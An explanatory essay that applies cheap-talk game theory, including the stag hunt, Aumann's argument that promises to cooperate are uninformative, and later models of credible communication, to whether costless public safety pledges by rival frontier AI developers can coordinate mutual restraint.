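# Whether costless public safety pledges can coordinate rival AI developers on mutual restraint

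## Unbonded safety pledges and the stag hunt

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, compete for customers, researchers and investment, and some of their own leaders say that this competition makes the technology more dangerous. Occasionally a developer publicly promises to keep a costly safeguard or to slow down, often without staking anything it would lose by breaking the promise. Whether such promises can get rivals to hold back together is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

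A recent promise shows the difficulty. In September 2026, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic, the developer he runs, to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check its safety practices. On 12 September, Sam Altman, chief executive of its rival OpenAI, called the idea a great one on X and wrote "we will do the same", according to The Times of Israel's *Tech bosses Sam Altman and Elon Musk back slowing AI development*. His post gave no date or terms and set no penalty for breaking the promise.

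Another developer deciding whether to take on similar burdens cannot tell from the wording of Altman's post alone whether his company means to let the evaluators in. A company that meant to do so would write what he wrote, but so might one that meant to carry on as before and would be glad to have its competitors busy with auditors.

### What makes a pledge cheap

Economists call such a message cheap talk. *Cheap Talk*, by Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin (1996), defines it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may affect the listener's beliefs. The sender remains free to act differently afterwards, and the listener cannot check the message when it arrives.

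Farrell and Rabin think that people who dismiss all costless talk are confusing "cheap" with "worthless". Such talk affects payoffs indirectly, through what listeners do in response. A misled listener makes a mistake, and if the two sides' interests are close enough, that mistake also hurts the speaker. This gives her a reason to tell the truth even though nothing compels her to.

An unbonded pledge is a public promise whose breach triggers no preset penalty, forfeited deposit or enforceable claim. It is close to cheap talk but not always identical, because a company that breaks its pledge may still annoy its customers or lose some of its staff. In the simplest analysis, a breach has no such consequences.

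Three other arrangements look similar from a distance:

- A contract gives somebody a claim that a court will enforce.
- A deposit is money or some other asset that the promiser hands over beforehand and forfeits on breach, so that breaking the promise costs something even if nobody sues. It can also work as what economists call a costly signal, a step too expensive for a pretender to copy.
- A verified act is conduct that the rival can confirm for itself, such as evaluators already at work in the building.

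Altman's post was none of these. Outsiders could begin to compare it with OpenAI's conduct only on 16 November, when the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. People immediately began arguing over whether the assessors' access matched what he had promised. Oddly, Altman was using cheap talk to promise a remedy for it, since Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key step for verifying any later commitment to slow down.

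### The stag hunt

Theorists model this situation as a stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between hunting a stag and hunting rabbits. They do very well if both hunt the stag and tolerably if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, he gets nothing, while the other has the rabbits to himself. The game theorist Robert Aumann used a version of this game in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), and Farrell and Rabin reproduce his payoffs.

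In the AI version, hunting stag becomes *restrain*, which means keeping the safeguards or slowing down. Hunting rabbits becomes *race*, which means dropping the safeguards and pressing ahead. Restraint is the efficient action because it leads to the best joint outcome, and racing is the fallback action because it is less risky. Each cell lists developer A's payoff first, then developer B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
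|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

These payoffs illustrate the structure of the game, and nobody has measured them for real AI companies. Both developers stay in business under joint restraint (9) or joint racing (7), but restraint gives them time to make their systems safe, while racing is more dangerous. A developer that restrains alone (0) loses ground commercially and gains little safety, because its rival builds the hazardous system anyway.

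A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The table contains two. If both developers restrain, each gets 9, and one that switched to racing would get 8. If both race, each gets 7, and one that switched to restraint would get 0. The two mixed cells are not equilibria, because the lone restrainer would gain by racing (7 instead of 0) and the lone racer would gain by restraining (9 instead of 8). Two rational developers with these payoffs can therefore settle into either mutual restraint or a race.

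To judge which equilibrium to expect, theorists can use two rankings from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 work. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than the other does. Mutual restraint is payoff-dominant because it gives each player 9, while mutual racing gives each 7. An equilibrium is risk-dominant if it is less risky for players who are unsure of each other. In a symmetric game like Aumann's, one can test for this by assuming that the rival is equally likely to choose either action and comparing the average payoffs. Restraint averages 4.5 and racing averages 7.5, so mutual racing is risk-dominant.

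The two standards therefore select different equilibria here, and theorists have struggled to choose between them. Harsanyi and Selten first held that rational players would settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but in 1995 Harsanyi changed his mind and gave priority to risk dominance.

In Aumann's table, the payoff from chasing rabbits depends on what the other hunter does, and this will matter a good deal. A hunter who chases rabbits gets 7 if the other does too and 8 if the other hunts stag, because a rabbit hunter with no competition catches more. In the AI version, a developer that races does a little better when its rival holds back. Carlsson and van Damme (1991), in *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games*, instead define the game, for any number of players, so that the safe action yields a fixed amount whatever the others do.

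### How confident a developer has to be

Risk dominance shows which action an undecided player favors. The critical belief is the lowest probability of the other player's cooperation at which cooperating is the better choice, so it shows how much her expectations would have to change for her to choose the other action.

Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will restrain. If A restrains, it gets 9 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise:

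9*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 9*p*

If A races, it gets 8 with probability *p* and 7 otherwise:

8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 + *p*

Restraint is the better choice when 9*p* exceeds 7 + *p*, so a developer in Aumann's game has to be more than 87.5 per cent sure that its rival will show restraint. Even at 80 per cent, restraint brings an average of 7.2 and racing brings 7.8. At 90 per cent, restraint brings 8.1 and racing brings 7.9.

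The critical belief is so high because a developer loses much more by restraining while its rival races than by racing while its rival restrains. It loses 7 points in the first case (0 instead of 7) and 1 point in the second (8 instead of 9). The critical belief is the first loss divided by the sum of the two, 7/(7 + 1). Changing the payoffs can therefore lower it without any change in trust. It would drop to 1/2 if a lone restrainer received 6 instead of 0, or if the reward for joint restraint rose from 9 to 15.

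A deposit also lowers how sure A must be that B will restrain. Suppose A had deposited 3 points with a third party and would forfeit them by racing. Racing would then bring 4 + *p* instead of 7 + *p*, and A would need to be only 50 per cent sure that B would restrain. With a deposit of more than 7 points, A would do better to restrain even if it were certain that B would race. B can work this out too, which gives B more reason to trust A. On the simple analysis, an unbonded pledge changes none of the payoffs and can affect only *p*.

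### Why belief does not help in a prisoner's dilemma

Moving *p* is useless in some games. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting pays more whatever the other player does, although both would do better by cooperating than by defecting together. Farrell and Rabin give an example in which two colleagues choose between high and low effort in a joint enterprise. With restraint in the place of high effort and racing in the place of low effort, their payoffs are these:

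| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| A races | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

The same calculation now gives restraint 7*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + 2*p*, and racing 8*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 + 2*p*. Racing is better by 1 point at every value of *p*, so there is no critical belief above which A would restrain. Even if A were certain that B would restrain, it would race and get 8 instead of 7. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, though both players would prefer mutual restraint. Farrell and Rabin conclude that low effort remains the better choice for each player "whatever they say."

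In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms contrasts the prisoner's dilemma, where individual rationality conflicts with mutual benefit, with the stag hunt, where the rational choice depends on what a player believes about the other player.

A small change in payoffs can turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoff in Aumann's table for racing against a restrained rival rose from 8 to 10, a developer would prefer to race even if it were sure of its rival's restraint. Which game developers face therefore depends on how much a company gains by racing while the others hold back.

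Commentators on AI often apply the prisoner's dilemma without checking that payoff. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the label on the ground that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had just signed a petition, reprinted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that similarly describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. This pressure, which may well be real, is consistent with both games. A lone restrainer does worse than a racer in Aumann's table too, and by a much wider margin (0 against 7, compared with 5 against 6 in the dilemma). The games differ in what a company would do if it were sure that its rivals *had* slowed down.

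### Why talk looks promising in a stag hunt

Talk works best when the players' interests fully align. Farrell and Rabin imagine Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together and can choose among three equally good restaurants. Each gets 3 points if they go to the same one and nothing if they go to different ones. Susan says where she is going, and Roberto goes there. She has no reason to mislead him, since a false statement would leave her eating alone.

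In a stag hunt, both players rank mutual restraint first. Some of the two chief executives' remarks fit this ranking. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would buy time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Altman conceded that safety measures have significant costs but added that "pacing will be well worth this cost", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. These remarks are also cheap talk, but if they are sincere, the two men already agree on the outcome they want but lack confidence in each other.

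That lack can be enough to prevent mutual restraint. A might be sure that B prefers mutual restraint and still race, because A doubts that B trusts A. B can guess that A has these doubts, which gives B a reason to race as well. A believable promise from either developer would break this cycle. If B's promise raised A's confidence that B would restrain above 7/8, A would restrain too. If B expected that, B would want to keep its promise, because it would get 9 points for restraining and 8 for racing.

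The promise's credibility depends on how likely B would be to make it while meaning to race. Suppose A starts out thinking B is equally likely to restrain or to race, and that B will certainly make the promise if it means to restrain. Let *r* be the probability that B makes the same promise when it means to race. By Bayes' rule, A's confidence that B will restrain should be 1/(1 + *r*) after hearing the promise. For A to restrain, this must exceed 7/8, so *r* must be below 1/7. If would-be racers make the promise half the time, A's confidence rises from 50 to about 67 per cent and A still races. If they always make it, A learns nothing and its confidence stays at 50 per cent.

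Aumann thought the last case was the right one, because even a player who means to take the fallback wants the other to cooperate. Farrell and Rabin saw the force of his argument but still suspected that talk would do "a good deal" to bring the hunters to the stag. Their disagreement bears on whether costless public promises, with no definite penalty for breaking them, can give rival AI developers enough confidence in one another to show restraint. A further question is whether those developers are playing a stag hunt at all.

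## Aumann's argument that a promise to cooperate tells the listener nothing

Economists have a reason to expect that two hunters who can talk will end up with the stag. As *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) describes it, the players would agree on the better equilibrium. Because it is an equilibrium, neither could gain by breaking the agreement alone, so the agreement would enforce itself.

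Aumann attacked this reasoning in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, a chapter in a volume honoring the economist Jacques Drèze. He accepted that a hunter does best to keep an agreement if the other hunter will keep it, but argued that the agreement gives neither any reason to think the other will keep it.

Aumann illustrated the argument with a story about two players, Alice and Bob, which *Language, meaning and games* (Demichelis and Weibull, 2008) reproduces. Alice is careful and would choose the fallback action if there were no agreement. She and Bob agree to take the efficient action, then each chooses alone. Alice is about to keep the agreement when she considers that Bob might not trust her and might choose the fallback. He would still want her to cooperate, because he would then get 8 instead of 7. He would also want her to cooperate if he planned to cooperate himself, so he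 would have made the agreement either way. Bob can reason the same way about her. Alice concludes that "neither one of us gets any information from the agreement" and chooses the fallback, as she would have done without it.

The argument has four steps:

1. Each player gains if the other cooperates, whatever she herself plans to do.
2. A player who plans to defect therefore has a reason to promise cooperation, just as a player who plans to cooperate does.
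3. Since both would make the same promise, hearing it does not help the listener to tell them apart.
4. A promise that leaves the listener's expectations where they were should leave her action where it was too.

Aumann's payoffs satisfy the spillover condition, the argument's opening premise. A hunter who plans to hunt stag gets 9 if the other hunter does too and 0 if not, so she has 9 points to gain from persuading him to hunt stag. One who plans to hunt rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if he competes with her for rabbits, so she has only 1 point to gain. But promising to hunt stag doesn't reduce her payoff, so 1 point is reason enough to do it.

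The promise does not separate the two types of hunter because it is costless. If making it meant giving up 2 points, the rabbit hunter would not promise, because she could gain back at most 1. The stag hunter would still promise if she expected to persuade the listener. Any loss between 1 and 9 points could separate the two types in this way.

Aumann concludes that talk leaves the players doing what they would have done anyway, which is not always the fallback. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) gives an example in which a lone stag hunter gets 6.9 instead of 0. The spillover condition still holds, so the promise is still uninformative. But a hunter now needs to be only about 9 per cent sure of her partner to prefer the stag, and most pairs would presumably hunt it without talking. The argument is discouraging only for players who start out with too little confidence in each other,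 such as a developer that needs to be 87.5 per cent sure of its rival but is less sure than that.

### Two tests of a promise

Farrell and Rabin separate two properties that earlier reasoning had treated as one. They imagine a listener who takes a statement in its ordinary sense and then considers whether to believe it. The listener asks whether the speaker would want to be believed if she is going to do what she says, and whether she might still want to be believed if she is going to do something else. When the answers are yes and no, the message is self-signaling, meaning that the speaker wants to send it if and only if it is true.

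The listener should also ask whether the speaker would have a reason to do what she said if she thought he believed her. If so, the message is self-committing, which means that the announced action and the listener's best reply to it form a Nash equilibrium. Anyone who holds that an agreement on an equilibrium enforces itself is therefore treating this test alone as sufficient.

Susan and Roberto want to meet at a restaurant, and she tells him she is going to Eatery 2. If she thinks he believes her, she expects to find him there and so wants to go. If she were going to Eatery 1, she would not want to send him to Eatery 2. Her message therefore passes both tests. Farrell and Rabin add a fourth, worse restaurant at the railroad station, where the two get only 1 point each for meeting. If they could not talk, the station might be the obvious place to look for somebody. Because they can talk,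 Susan names one of the better restaurants.

In a prisoner's dilemma, Susan promises to work hard on a joint project and asks Roberto to do the same. If he works hard, she gets 7 for keeping her promise and 8 for breaking it, so the promise is not self-committing. It is not self-signaling either, because she wants him to believe it even if she plans to slack, since she would then get 8 if he works hard and 6 if he does not.

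Farrell and Rabin call the two hunters in Aumann's stag hunt Artemis and Calliope. If Artemis promises to hunt stag and Calliope believes her and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 for keeping the promise and 8 for breaking it, so the promise is self-committing. But it is not self-signaling, because Artemis also wants Calliope to believe it if she intends to hunt rabbits, since she then gets 8 instead of 7. The example interested theorists because Artemis would want to keep the promise if Calliope believed it, but would still make it if she did not intend to keep it.

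In a stag hunt that Charness takes from earlier experiments, two players get 1,000 points each if both choose the efficient action. A player who chooses it alone gets nothing, and the fallback gives 800 whatever the other player does. A promise to cooperate is self-committing here, because a player whose promise is believed gets 1,000 by keeping it and only 800 by breaking it. A player who plans to take the fallback gets 800 whether or not she deceives anybody, so she gains nothing by making a false promise.

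| Game | Speaker's payoff if the other goes along: keeps her word / breaks it | Payoff to a speaker who breaks her word: other goes along / does not | Self-committing? | Self-signaling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 3 / 0 | 0 / up to 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7 / 8 | 8 / 6 | No | No |
| Aumann's stag hunt | 9 / 8 | 8 / 7 | Yes | No |
| Stag hunt with fixed fallback | 1,000 / 800 | 800 / 800 | Yes | Only if ties go to honesty |

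Aumann's argument assumes that a player who plans to defect still wants the other player to cooperate. With a fixed fallback, a defector gets the same payoff whatever the other player does, so she has no reason to care. Clark and colleagues say that Aumann's argument does not apply for this reason. If she has even a faint preference for telling the truth, she will not promise to cooperate, so anyone who hears the promise can infer that the speaker means it.

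This exception is narrow, because a player who gains nothing by lying also loses nothing by it. If all planned defectors promised to cooperate out of habit, the promise would again be worthless. Accounts of Aumann's argument differ on what a player says when she does not care whether the listener believes her. Demichelis and Weibull state his requirement more loosely than Clark and colleagues do. They require only that a defector get *no less* when the other player cooperates, which would bring the fixed fallback within the argument again.

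The exception depends on an unusual payoff. In the AI version, a developer that raced would have to do exactly as well whether its rival raced or held back. If the rival's restraint brought the racing developer even a few extra customers, and nothing offset that gain, the developer would have a reason to encourage that restraint with a false promise.

### Whether the speaker has already decided

In 1988, two years before Aumann's chapter appeared in print, Farrell objected to the step from wanting the other player's cooperation to promising one's own. In a passage that Charness quotes, Farrell wrote that it matters whether a player chooses her move before or after her message. He found Aumann's criticism "compelling" if she chooses the move first, but thought that "matters are rather unclear" if she chooses it afterwards.

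Suppose Artemis has already set her rabbit traps and cannot change her plans. Her words can now affect only what Calliope does, and she would rather Calliope hunt the stag, so she says "stag". She would say the same if she had prepared to hunt the stag herself. In this case, Aumann is right that her promise tells Calliope nothing about which she will hunt.

Now suppose Artemis is still free to choose and expects Calliope to believe whatever she says. Announcing rabbits and hunting them brings her 7, announcing the stag but hunting rabbits brings 8, and announcing the stag and hunting it brings 9. Since a successful lie brings her less than a kept promise, she has no motive to deceive. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a successful liar gets the best payoff in the table.

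In a stag hunt, a speaker has a motive to lie if she doubts that her promise will work but thinks it may help a little. Suppose Artemis believes that her promise would raise the chance of Calliope hunting stag from 30 to 50 per cent. If Artemis hunts rabbits, she can expect 7.3 points without the promise and 7.5 with it. If she makes the promise and keeps it, she can expect only 4.5. She will therefore promise to hunt stag and then hunt rabbits, even though she is still free to choose stag after making the promise. When speakers decide after sending the message, only those who expect listeners to doubt them have a motive to mislead.

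Aumann's own story is of this kind. Alice and Bob choose their moves after they have agreed to cooperate, and Alice is about to cooperate when her doubts return. She worries that Bob distrusted her from the beginning, in which case he would have agreed just as readily as if he had trusted her. So an agreement can be uninformative even when neither player's move was fixed before the conversation, and it is enough that one player's distrust was already fixed.

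Aumann's argument survives Farrell's distinction, but it now depends on more than the payoffs, because the listener has to take seriously the possibility that the speaker does not expect to convince her. Charness ran an experiment to test whether people behave differently when they decide what to do before they speak. Whether a developer has already decided when it makes a pledge depends on the company and can't be worked out from the payoffs.

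### Speakers who would rather not lie

Farrell and Rabin suspect that talk will still help in the stag hunt, but they offer no proof. They base this suspicion on how people ordinarily use language, which they think game theorists have described badly.

People seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than the theory implies they should. Farrell and Rabin cite a bargaining experiment in which each side had private information and the participants could talk freely. The participants achieved more of the possible gains from trade than theory says they could if they lied whenever it benefited them. Farrell and Rabin take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when they have an incentive to lie.

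If they are right, Aumann correctly describes the defector's motive but mispredicts her behavior. Some of those who plan to defect will keep quiet, so the promise will carry some information. How much it helps depends on how much the listener already trusted the speaker. A developer that starts out 50 per cent sure its rival will cooperate can safely restrain itself only if fewer than one in seven would-be racers make the promise. If it starts out 80 per cent sure, the limit rises to four in seven. Such promises are most useful between players who nearly trust each other already, and may do nothing for more distrustful players, who need them most.

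Part of the dispute is therefore a question of fact about what share of those who intend to defect will still promise to cooperate. Aumann's argument implies that the share is at or near 100 per cent. Farrell and Rabin's evidence suggests that it is lower among individuals, but does not establish the share among companies, whose public statements need not reflect any one person's reluctance to lie.

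### When a breach brings punishment

The premise that a defector always wants the other side to cooperate may not hold if the payoffs depend on what happens after a breach. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with an example of collusion between two firms.

Two firms have been competing, each producing the output that is most profitable given what the other produces. One now says to the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Farrell and Rabin read this as a proposal that each firm produce half of what a monopolist would, and that both go back to competing as before if either ever produces more. If the firms care enough about future profits, the proposal is self-committing, because neither can gain by cheating on a rival that follows the plan.

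An offer to cut output is not self-signaling, because a firm that has no intention of cutting its own output would still like its rival to do so. The firm would earn higher profits for one period at the rival's expense. The rival would then resume ordinary competition, leaving the firm no worse off from then on than if it had never made the offer.

In a footnote, Farrell and Rabin add that this would change if the punishment left the cheating firm sufficiently *worse* off than if the firms had never tried to collude. They think the punishment may be that severe in practice. A firm that planned to cheat would then prefer its rival to decline the invitation to collude, so only a firm that meant to keep its word would want its rival to accept.

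The same repair works on Aumann's payoffs. A developer that lures its rival into restraint and then races gets 8, compared with 7 from an open race. If the rival discovers the breach and retaliates in a way that costs the developer 2 points, the developer ends up with 6 and would have done better if nobody had believed its promise. A developer that intends to restrain itself still wants its rival to believe it, so the two kinds of developer no longer have the same reason to make the promise.

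Rivals therefore cannot make their pledges more credible simply by threatening to race again. Resuming the race returns the side that broke its pledge to a payoff of 7, which it would have had anyway. For its pledge to be credible, it would have to lose something more by breaking it, and the other side would have to expect that loss in advance. An unbonded pledge sets no such penalty, so any deterrent has to come from outside the pledge.

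Farrell and Rabin think invitations to collude may do harm even when punishment is mild. Antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices, and they think experiments and common sense generally support the law. They say we cannot be confident that such talk fails just because it is not self-signaling, and they take the same view of the stag hunt.

### Harsanyi's change of mind

Theorists of equilibrium selection used Aumann's argument first to justify payoff dominance and later to abandon it. Clark and colleagues see Aumann's influence in how Harsanyi and Selten defended payoff dominance in 1988. The two men conceded that free communication "in itself may not help" players to reach the better equilibrium, so a theorist who believed that rational players would reach it had to make payoff dominance part of the definition of rationality.

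Aumann's argument also led Harsanyi to switch later to risk dominance. In a passage that Charness quotes from *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), Harsanyi wrote that "further reflection on the Aumann (1990) arguments" had convinced him to drop payoff dominance altogether. His new theory measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, and uses these measurements to derive a theoretical probability for each equilibrium.

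Harsanyi helped found the field, so his reversal is good evidence that the argument is hard to dismiss. But he was revising a theory of what ideally rational players should expect, so it doesn't show what people do after making promises to each other. Charness, writing five years later, still considered the relevance of payoff dominance unsettled.

### Whether the listener need not or cannot believe

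People who cite Aumann tend to conflate the claim that a listener *need not* believe a promise to cooperate with the much stronger claim that she *cannot* rationally believe it. The stag hunt does not support the stronger claim.

The weaker claim holds for all cheap talk. Every game preceded by costless messages has a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages mean nothing and everyone rightly ignores them. Speakers lose nothing by sending random messages if nobody listens, and nobody gains by listening to random messages. In the restaurant game, Roberto could treat "I'm off to Eatery 2" as meaningless, though Farrell and Rabin remark that people who think this way tend to end up at different restaurants.

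Aumann has a better reason for doubt than that. Farrell and Rabin distinguish a listener who doesn't understand a message from one who understands it but doesn't find it credible. They think a shared language rules out only the first failure. Roberto would have to be obtuse to ignore Susan, but Calliope is entitled to ignore Artemis's promise, because she understands it and has noticed that someone planning to hunt rabbits would say the same thing.

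Calliope could still be right to believe Artemis's promise to hunt stag. Suppose hunters in their community generally keep such promises and everyone knows it. Calliope believes Artemis and goes after the stag. Artemis then gets 9 by joining her and 8 by hunting rabbits, so she keeps her word, and Calliope was right to trust her. In another community, everyone considers such promises empty. Artemis makes one, expects Calliope to ignore it, and hunts rabbits, so Calliope was right to ignore it. Either set of expectations can sustain itself. Charness calls both views "internally consistent" and says that everything depends on beliefs and credibility.

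In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a listener who knows that the speaker cares only about the game's payoffs cannot reasonably believe her promise to cooperate, because she would break it whether or not the listener trusted her.

A promise alone cannot create trust that the hunters lack, since a hunter in the distrustful community uses the same words. Theorists who want talk to succeed generally have to add assumptions. The economist Julian Jamison, for instance, models players who can exchange as many messages as they like before they act. He makes what he calls minimal assumptions about which messages are credible, and if the players also choose their messages well, they reach an efficient equilibrium. In Aumann's example, Alice would still need a reason to accept even those minimal assumptions about Bob's messages.

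## Models in which costless promises still change behaviour

Alice gives up on her agreement with Bob because she thinks that he would promise anything that might help him, that he reasons as she does, and that he may have distrusted her from the start. Theorists have since built models that drop one or another of these beliefs, and in most of them a costless promise leads both hunters to choose the stag. This result always depends on an assumption about people as well as on the payoffs, for instance that people dislike lying or tend to take each other at their word.

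### Speakers who avoid pointless lies

In Demichelis and Weibull's model, players prefer the honest statement only when the material payoffs are exactly equal, so they would lie to gain a penny. They share a language in which they can announce any action precisely or say that they promise nothing.

This changes the second step of Aumann's argument, but only where lying is useless. Suppose every hunter says "stag" and then hunts rabbits. Nobody believes the promise any more, so a hunter gets 7 whatever she says and would rather be honest and say "rabbits". The empty promises therefore stop, but the hunters can still keep hunting rabbits, because each can say that she promises nothing.

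A preference this weak does not guarantee honesty. Demichelis and Weibull give the example of two friends who both propose the bad restaurant as a joke and then meet at the good one. If one of them dropped the joke and proposed the good restaurant, the other would be confused and go to the bad one.

Demichelis and Weibull also need evolution to get players from rabbits to the stag. In their model, a large population plays the game repeatedly in random pairs, and more successful habits spread. They prove that in any equilibrium there is some statement that nobody makes. Suppose it is "stag", and a few newcomers start saying it and hunting stag only with partners who say it too. They get 7 against the old population, as everybody does, but 9 against each other, so their habit spreads. Theorists call this a secret handshake, an idea from Arthur Robson. In the long run, mutual stag hunting is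 the only stable outcome, however risky the stag is.

Impostors could say "stag" but hunt rabbits. With Aumann's payoffs, sincere newcomers earn more than impostors only if they make up over seven-eighths of the people using the handshake, the same threshold as the critical belief. The proof requires only that one kind of newcomer could take over, and it doesn't establish how long this would take in a real population.

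A stronger dislike of lying works more directly. If lying felt as bad as losing 2 points, no hunter would lie to gain 1. But according to *Meaningful Talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani showed that this dislike turns language from cheap talk into a costly signal, which means the promise works because it is not quite costless.

Hurkens (1996), in *Multi-sided pre-play communication by burning money*, replaces costless messages with the option to destroy part of one's own payoff before the game. Any number of players can have this option. Under his notion of rational play, those who have it get their preferred outcome without anyone destroying any payoff.

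Aumann's payoffs show how that could happen. Suppose one hunter can publicly burn 1.1 points. If she burned them and then hunted rabbits, she would get at most 6.9, less than the 7 she could guarantee by hunting rabbits without burning any. A partner who sees her burn the points can therefore infer that she is hunting stag and join her, which leaves her with 7.9. If she burns nothing, she must expect at least the 7.9 she could have had by burning them. Hunting rabbits would give her that much only if she were at least 90 per cent sure that her partner would hunt stag, and hunting stag would then give her at least 8.1. Her partner can again infer that she is hunting stag and join her, and both get 9.

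Burning points would be convincing even after she had hunted, since a rabbit hunter would not give up 1.1 points to gain 1. If a lie gained more points, she would have to burn more, and in either case she needs something to burn. Jamison (2020), in *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection*, notes that even an arbitrarily small cost of sending messages would eliminate babbling equilibria, though the model would no longer be one of cheap talk.

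### Listeners who take words literally

Alice's pessimism also depends on Bob being as clever as she is. *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2010) drops this assumption and uses the level-k model, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think. A zero-step player chooses his action at random and truthfully announces it. He may exist only in other players' beliefs. A one-step player expects to meet a zero-step player, a two-step player expects to meet a one-step player, and so on. All of them tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying.

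If the hunters can't communicate, everyone who reasons at least one step hunts rabbits. A hunter who reasons one step expects her partner to choose at random, so she hunts rabbits, the risk-dominant action. One who reasons two steps expects her partner to hunt rabbits and does the same.

Now suppose one hunter can speak before the hunt. A one-step speaker thinks her partner will act at random whatever he hears, so she hunts rabbits and, with no reason to lie, says so. A one-step listener believes the announcement and hunts the same animal. A two-step speaker foresees this, so she promises to hunt the stag and does, which earns her 9 instead of the 8 she would get by lying.

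If both hunters speak at once, a one-step hunter plans to do whatever her partner announces, so she does not yet know what she will do and picks her own announcement at random. A two-step hunter expects her partner to copy her, so she announces that she will hunt the stag and does so whatever she hears.

| Steps of reasoning | Only speaker | Only listener | Both speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Says "rabbits", hunts rabbits | Does what the speaker announced | Speaks at random, then does what the other announced |
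| Two or more | Says "stag", hunts stag | Does what the speaker announced | Says "stag", hunts stag |

Two-way talk fails only when two one-step hunters meet. Each copies the other's random announcement, so all four outcomes are equally likely and the average payoff is 6. One-way talk fails whenever the speaker is a one-step hunter, but the loss is smaller because both players then hunt rabbits and get 7. If half the population are one-step hunters, the average payoff is 8 with one-way talk and 8.25 with two-way talk. Two-way talk is better as long as one-step hunters make up less than two-thirds of the population.

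Ellingsen and Östling think their model captures how a promise reassures people. A promise to hunt stag is self-signaling only when it comes from the truthful player at the lowest level of reasoning, but it is self-committing for everybody else, and that is enough to reassure hunters who think at least two steps ahead. The result depends on players having some preference for telling the truth. Ellingsen and Östling acknowledge that talk would have no effect without it, but they defend the assumption by pointing out that communication matters in many experiments.

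### Listeners who believe whatever they can

Another way to address Alice's doubts is to assume that she doesn't distrust the speaker without reason. *Believing When Credible* (Schlag and Vida, 2020) assumes that the listener believes the speaker whenever his language is credible. The speaker first chooses this language, meaning the set of statements he might make, which can be as vague as he likes. It is credible if the listener could believe every statement in it and still be right.

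Suppose a hunter can announce which animal he is going to hunt. If his partner believes him, she hunts the animal he names, and he then does best to hunt it too. Either promise is therefore credible, so he announces the stag and both get 9. In one of the equilibria, she hunts stag even if he says nothing, because she knows he could have made a believable promise.

If he speaks only after he has hunted, the same language is no longer credible, because he would say "stag" whichever animal he had hunted. His partner therefore ignores him, and talk doesn't help them choose between the equilibria. Schlag and Vida thus formalise Farrell's intuition about timing, but their result depends heavily on the listener's goodwill. In an earlier version of the paper, Schlag and Vida (2015) wrote that believing others makes most sense when the players know each other.

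Talk about plans can also fail when all the players want the same thing. Schlag and Vida construct a game in which one equilibrium is best for everyone, but every equilibrium includes a particular action by the speaker. He can never credibly say that he will avoid that action, so his partner cannot believe everything he might say.

In Jamison's model, players start from a common forecast of how people usually play, then announce their plans simultaneously over repeated rounds. At first, an announcement is credible if it is self-committing. Later, it is credible if the announced action would be a good reply either to the forecast or to what the other player has credibly announced so far. In Aumann's game, "stag" is credible from the start, and each repetition gives the other hunter more reason to answer "stag". "Rabbits" is also credible, so the players still have to choose their announcements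 well. Jamison shows that they reach an efficient equilibrium if neither uses an announcement strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

Matthew Rabin modeled a shorter negotiation in 1994. As Demichelis and Weibull describe it, the players make simultaneous proposals for several rounds, and if they all propose the same equilibrium, they have agreed to play it. This assumes away Alice's worry about what happens after an agreement. In *Let's talk it over*, Vincent Crawford re-examined the work of Farrell and Rabin using level-k reasoning. He partly supports their assumptions about language but concludes that their "agreements" do not amount to a full meeting of minds.

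Andreas Blume's 1998 model assumes that listeners are only slightly credulous, in that they get a small bonus for acting on what they hear. Over time, people in a large population adopt habits that do well against a sample of current behavior. A 1996 draft of the same work, *Communication, Risk and Efficiency in Games*, finds that risk matters, unlike Demichelis and Weibull. One-way talk becomes less effective as the underlying game becomes riskier, and talk by several players can be more effective than talk by one. In another version, Blume showed that a lone speaker gets her favorite equilibrium if it is not too risky for her. Aumann's stag hunt is a hard case because playing stag requires 87.5 per cent confidence that the other player will do the same.

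### Speakers with hidden payoffs

In the models so far, every player knows the others' payoffs. Baliga and Morris (1998), in *Cheap Talk and Co-ordination with Payoff Uncertainty*, drop this assumption and prove a version of Aumann's claim. If each player's preference over the other's action does not depend on her own action or private circumstances, cheap talk cannot produce any equilibrium outcome that was not already possible without it. A player who always prefers the other to cooperate, as the spillover condition requires, has such a preference.

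If one statement made a rival more likely to show restraint than another did, every speaker would choose it, including those who meant to race. The rival would then learn nothing about the speaker from it.

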